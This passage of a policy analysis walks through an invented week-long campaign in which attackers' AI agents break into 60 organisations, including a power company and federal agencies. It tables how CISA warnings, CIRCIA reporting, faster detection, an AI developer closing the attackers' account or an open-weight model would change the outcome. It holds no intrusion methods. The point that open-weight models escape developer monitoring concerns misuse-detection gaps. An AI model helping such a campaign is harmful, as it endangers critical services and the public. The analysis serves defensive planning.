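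| Time | Event | Organisations entered so far |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The agents enter a power company | 1 |
| Monday, noon | They have administrator access there | 3 |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | They enter the first federal civilian agency | 6 |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | The power company notices | 21 |
| Tuesday, 4 p.m. | **The first report** reaches CISA, from the federal agency | 26 |
| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | A third agency reports; CISA and the FBI ask for a coordination group | 41 |
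| Wednesday, 2 p.m. | **The coordination group** meets | 45 |
| Wednesday, 4 p.m. | CISA issues **the directive** and a public warning | 46 |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Agencies must have installed **the update** | 60 |
| Friday, 9 a.m. | The power company's report would be due under CIRCIA | 60 |

In this example, the agents reach all 60 organisations even though everyone obeys the law. By the time CISA issues its directive, the agents have entered six of the eight federal civilian agencies, so the directive can protect at most two. The patching deadline arrives as the campaign ends.

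Most of the other victims have no deadline for installing the update, and Verizon's 43-day median suggests that many would still be exposed six weeks later.

Some of the assumptions are generous. If CISA took a day instead of six hours to issue its warning, the warning would go out at 10 a.m. on Thursday, after the last break-in. If the coordination group took three days to form, as the SolarWinds group did after that attack became public, it would first meet on Saturday.

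The assumption about noticing could be wrong in either direction. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, August 2026) describes a CISA test in which the agency's own testers got into both a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly detected and blocked them, but the government organisation didn't act on its security alerts. If a victim ignores its alerts, the deadline for reporting the incident may never start running.

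### Changing one assumption at a time

CISA's warning on Wednesday afternoon is the first chance for most organisations to protect themselves. The table shows how much sooner help would arrive if only one thing changed.

| What changes | When help arrives | Organisations already entered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wednesday, 4 p.m. | 46 |
| CIRCIA applies, and companies report at the deadline | Wednesday, 4 p.m. | 46 |
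| Every victim reports within an hour of noticing | Tuesday, about 6:30 p.m. | 28 |
| Victims notice after three hours instead of 24 | Tuesday, 7 p.m. | 29 |
| The AI developer spots the campaign and closes the account | Monday, 8 p.m. | 10 |
| The attackers use an open-weight model | Wednesday, 4 p.m. | 46 |

**Reporting at the CIRCIA deadline** changes nothing during the attack, because the power company's report arrives a day after the agents have finished. The report could still help investigators find the attackers, and it could protect organisations outside this group of 60 if the agents went on to attack others.

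**Same-day voluntary reports** bring the warning forward by almost 22 hours, because CISA no longer has to wait for three federal agencies to notice. Even if only every second victim reported, CISA could still issue the warning before 9 p.m. on Tuesday, when the agents would have entered 30 organisations.

A warning helps only the organisations that act on it. With same-day reports, 32 organisations are still untouched when CISA issues the warning. If half of them disconnect the program in time, 16 escape, compared with seven in the original timeline.

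**An AI developer** makes the largest difference because it can stop the agents directly. Suppose its monitoring flags the account on Monday afternoon and its staff close it at 8 p.m. If all three teams of agents depend on that account, 50 of the 60 organisations escape. If each team has its own account and the developer finds only one, about 17 escape.

The developer could also phone CISA at 8 p.m. with its evidence and the list of targets. If CISA accepted this as proof of a campaign, it could issue a warning by 2 a.m. on Tuesday. Even if the attackers had immediately switched to another company's model, they would have entered only 15 organisations by then. The phone call is therefore almost as valuable as closing the account, and the developer should make it the same evening.

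These gains disappear if the developer is slow. Anthropic needed about ten days to deal with the 2025 espionage campaign, and OpenAI discovered its role at Hugging Face a week too late. In the invented campaign, a developer that finished investigating before it acted would be too late to protect anyone on the list.

**An open-weight model** leaves the original timeline unchanged, because that timeline already assumed no developer would notice. But it rules out the fastest remedy. Officials can't know in advance which kind of model attackers will use, so a plan that relies on a developer's phone call could fail completely.

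Same-day reports work whichever model the attackers use, and are much more valuable when victims also notice the intrusion sooner. If every victim noticed within three hours and reported an hour later, CISA would have its third report by about 3:30 p.m. on Monday and could issue a warning by 9:30 p.m. The agents would have entered 11 organisations by then, only one more than when the developer closed the account. The attack would still be under way, so the result would depend on how many people with the authority to disconnect the program read the warning late on a Monday.

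CISA could test this with a functional exercise that starts in the evening and runs without pauses. It could run the campaign twice, first with a cooperative AI developer and then with an open-weight model, and record how long each call, decision and disconnection takes. The players should also form a coordination group early enough to see what it does, which didn't happen in Cyber Storm IX.
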